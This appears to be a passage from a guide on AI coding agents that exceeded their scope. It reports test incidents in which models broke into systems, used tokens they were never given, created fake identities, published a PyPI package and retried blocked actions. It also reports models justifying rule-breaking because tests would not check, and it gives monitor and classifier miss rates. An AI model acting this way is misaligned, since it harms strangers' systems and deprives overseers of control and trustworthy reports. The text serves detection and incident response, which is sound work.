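The tests differed from normal use in ways that made harm more likely. The agents' task was to break into something, so attacking a system looked like progress. The models ran without their usual filters. In Anthropic's incidents, each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work with nobody stepping in. None of these conditions applies when a user asks for a leap-year fix. AISI reported no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

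The rates therefore can't be applied to a project like `calendar`. They vary widely even among tests. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs in 141,006, and AISI found ten in 122.

In ordinary work, unlike in the tests, a coding agent often starts with real credentials and a legitimate connection to the platform, so it can do serious damage without breaking into anything. The PocketOS agent, for example, caused damage by using a token and acting on a wrong guess.

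Milder versions of the same reasoning appear in training. Anthropic used a classifier to look for episodes in which a model recognised a rule, justified ignoring it and then broke it. The classifier flagged about 2% of episodes late in Mythos 5's training. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check whether it had followed the rule. In Ana's project, this failure is more likely than an attack on a stranger, and review can catch it.

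Normal safeguards would have stopped much, but not all, of what happened in the tests. Anthropic estimates that the classifier behind Claude Code's automatic approval would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. A separate monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

### Limits that hold over a long task

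The scope reminder that worked 90% of the time lost more than half its effect within three turns. A rule that Ana writes at the start of a task may be hundreds of turns old by the time it matters. She should still write it, but she should also use a narrow token and an allowlist, because their restrictions don't weaken as the context grows.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises the company's testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a claim about the environment, and if it is false, the agent has a reason to treat whatever it finds as fake. Partners should also confirm beforehand that the task can be solved. For a coding agent, this means checking that the tests run, the packages install and the token can push to the branch.

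### Signs that show early

Most of these incidents left visible traces long before anyone looked. Three of the incidents in Anthropic's tests began in April and a fourth dates from January, but the company found them in July and August. The first two organisations it contacted hadn't noticed the intrusions. AISI's agents were active from 25 July, and an alert exposed them on 28 July.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Possible innocent cause |
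|---|---|---|
| Connections to unexpected hosts | AISI's alert was for data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from | A new package or documentation site |
| New accounts, email addresses or phone numbers | Mythos 5 registered with PyPI and created fake identities on GitHub | Hardly any in a coding task |
| Credentials that nobody gave the agent | The PocketOS agent used a token from an unrelated file | A test login described in the project's instructions |
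| Repeated attempts at a blocked action | In replays, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action after a block | An unreliable network |
| A wider search after the target disappears | The research model scanned its target's neighbours | A service that has moved |
| Repeated attempts to quit | The Opus 4.6 version tried eight times | None, because something is wrong with the task |

If an agent contacts an unexpected host, an alert is enough, since agents often have good reasons to look something up. Creating an account or using an unfamiliar credential should end the session automatically, unless the task calls for it. In its own tests, Anthropic now blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when its classifier detects an attempt to leave the environment. For an unattended agent, ending the task is safer than only blocking the action, because the agent could otherwise look for another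 way.

### What to do when it happens

Suppose Ana asks an agent to update a package that `calendar` depends on. The update fails because of a bug in the package. An hour later she finds that the agent has opened a pull request on the package's own repository, argued with its maintainer and published a patched copy to PyPI under a new name. She should respond in this order:

1. **Stop the process.** The agent can do more damage every minute it runs. Ana should end the session, anything it started in the background and any workflow that could restart it, then disconnect the machine from the network without deleting it. AISI stopped all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Asking the agent to explain itself or clean up first gives it more turns in which to act.
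2. **Revoke credentials.** A token keeps working after the process that used it has ended, and the agent may have copied it elsewhere. Ana should replace every credential the agent could read, not just the one she gave it. She also needs to disable any keys, tokens or accounts that the agent created.
3. **Preserve the logs.** Temporary machines disappear and some platform records expire within days, so Ana should copy the session log, the network log and the platform's audit log to a place the agent never had access to. This comes before any repair, because repairs change the evidence. Anthropic could find its fourth incident months later only because it had kept the transcripts.
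4. **List every outside write.** This includes commits, comments, pull requests, releases, packages, messages and changed settings. The agent's own summary isn't reliable enough for this. AISI used automated scans and then had experts read the transcripts.
5. **Undo.** Ana can close the pull request, delete stray branches and revert commits. For changes on someone else's system, she should ask the owner first. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left behind.
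6. **Notify those affected.** They may not know that anything happened, and only they can check their own systems. The message should tell them what the agent did, when, from which account and what they need to check. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and contacted the organisations on the Monday.

For the fourth step, if the agent has its own GitHub account, Ana can search for its activity with her own login:

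```
gh search prs --author calendar-agent --created ">=2026-12-01"
gh search issues --include-prs --commenter calendar-agent
```

The first command lists the pull requests that the account opened, and the second lists the issues and pull requests it commented on. Neither finds anything the agent did under another name or on another service, so she also has to compare the results with the session and network logs. If the agent used her own account, she has to separate its actions from hers by when they happened.

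Ana shouldn't wait for the full list before dealing with a harmful package that strangers can install. As soon as she has stopped the agent and revoked its credentials, she should save a copy of the package as evidence and ask PyPI to remove it. Removal doesn't affect copies that people have already installed. Mythos 5's package was public for less than an hour and still ran on 15 systems, so in a case like this, Ana has to warn users at the same time as she contacts PyPI.
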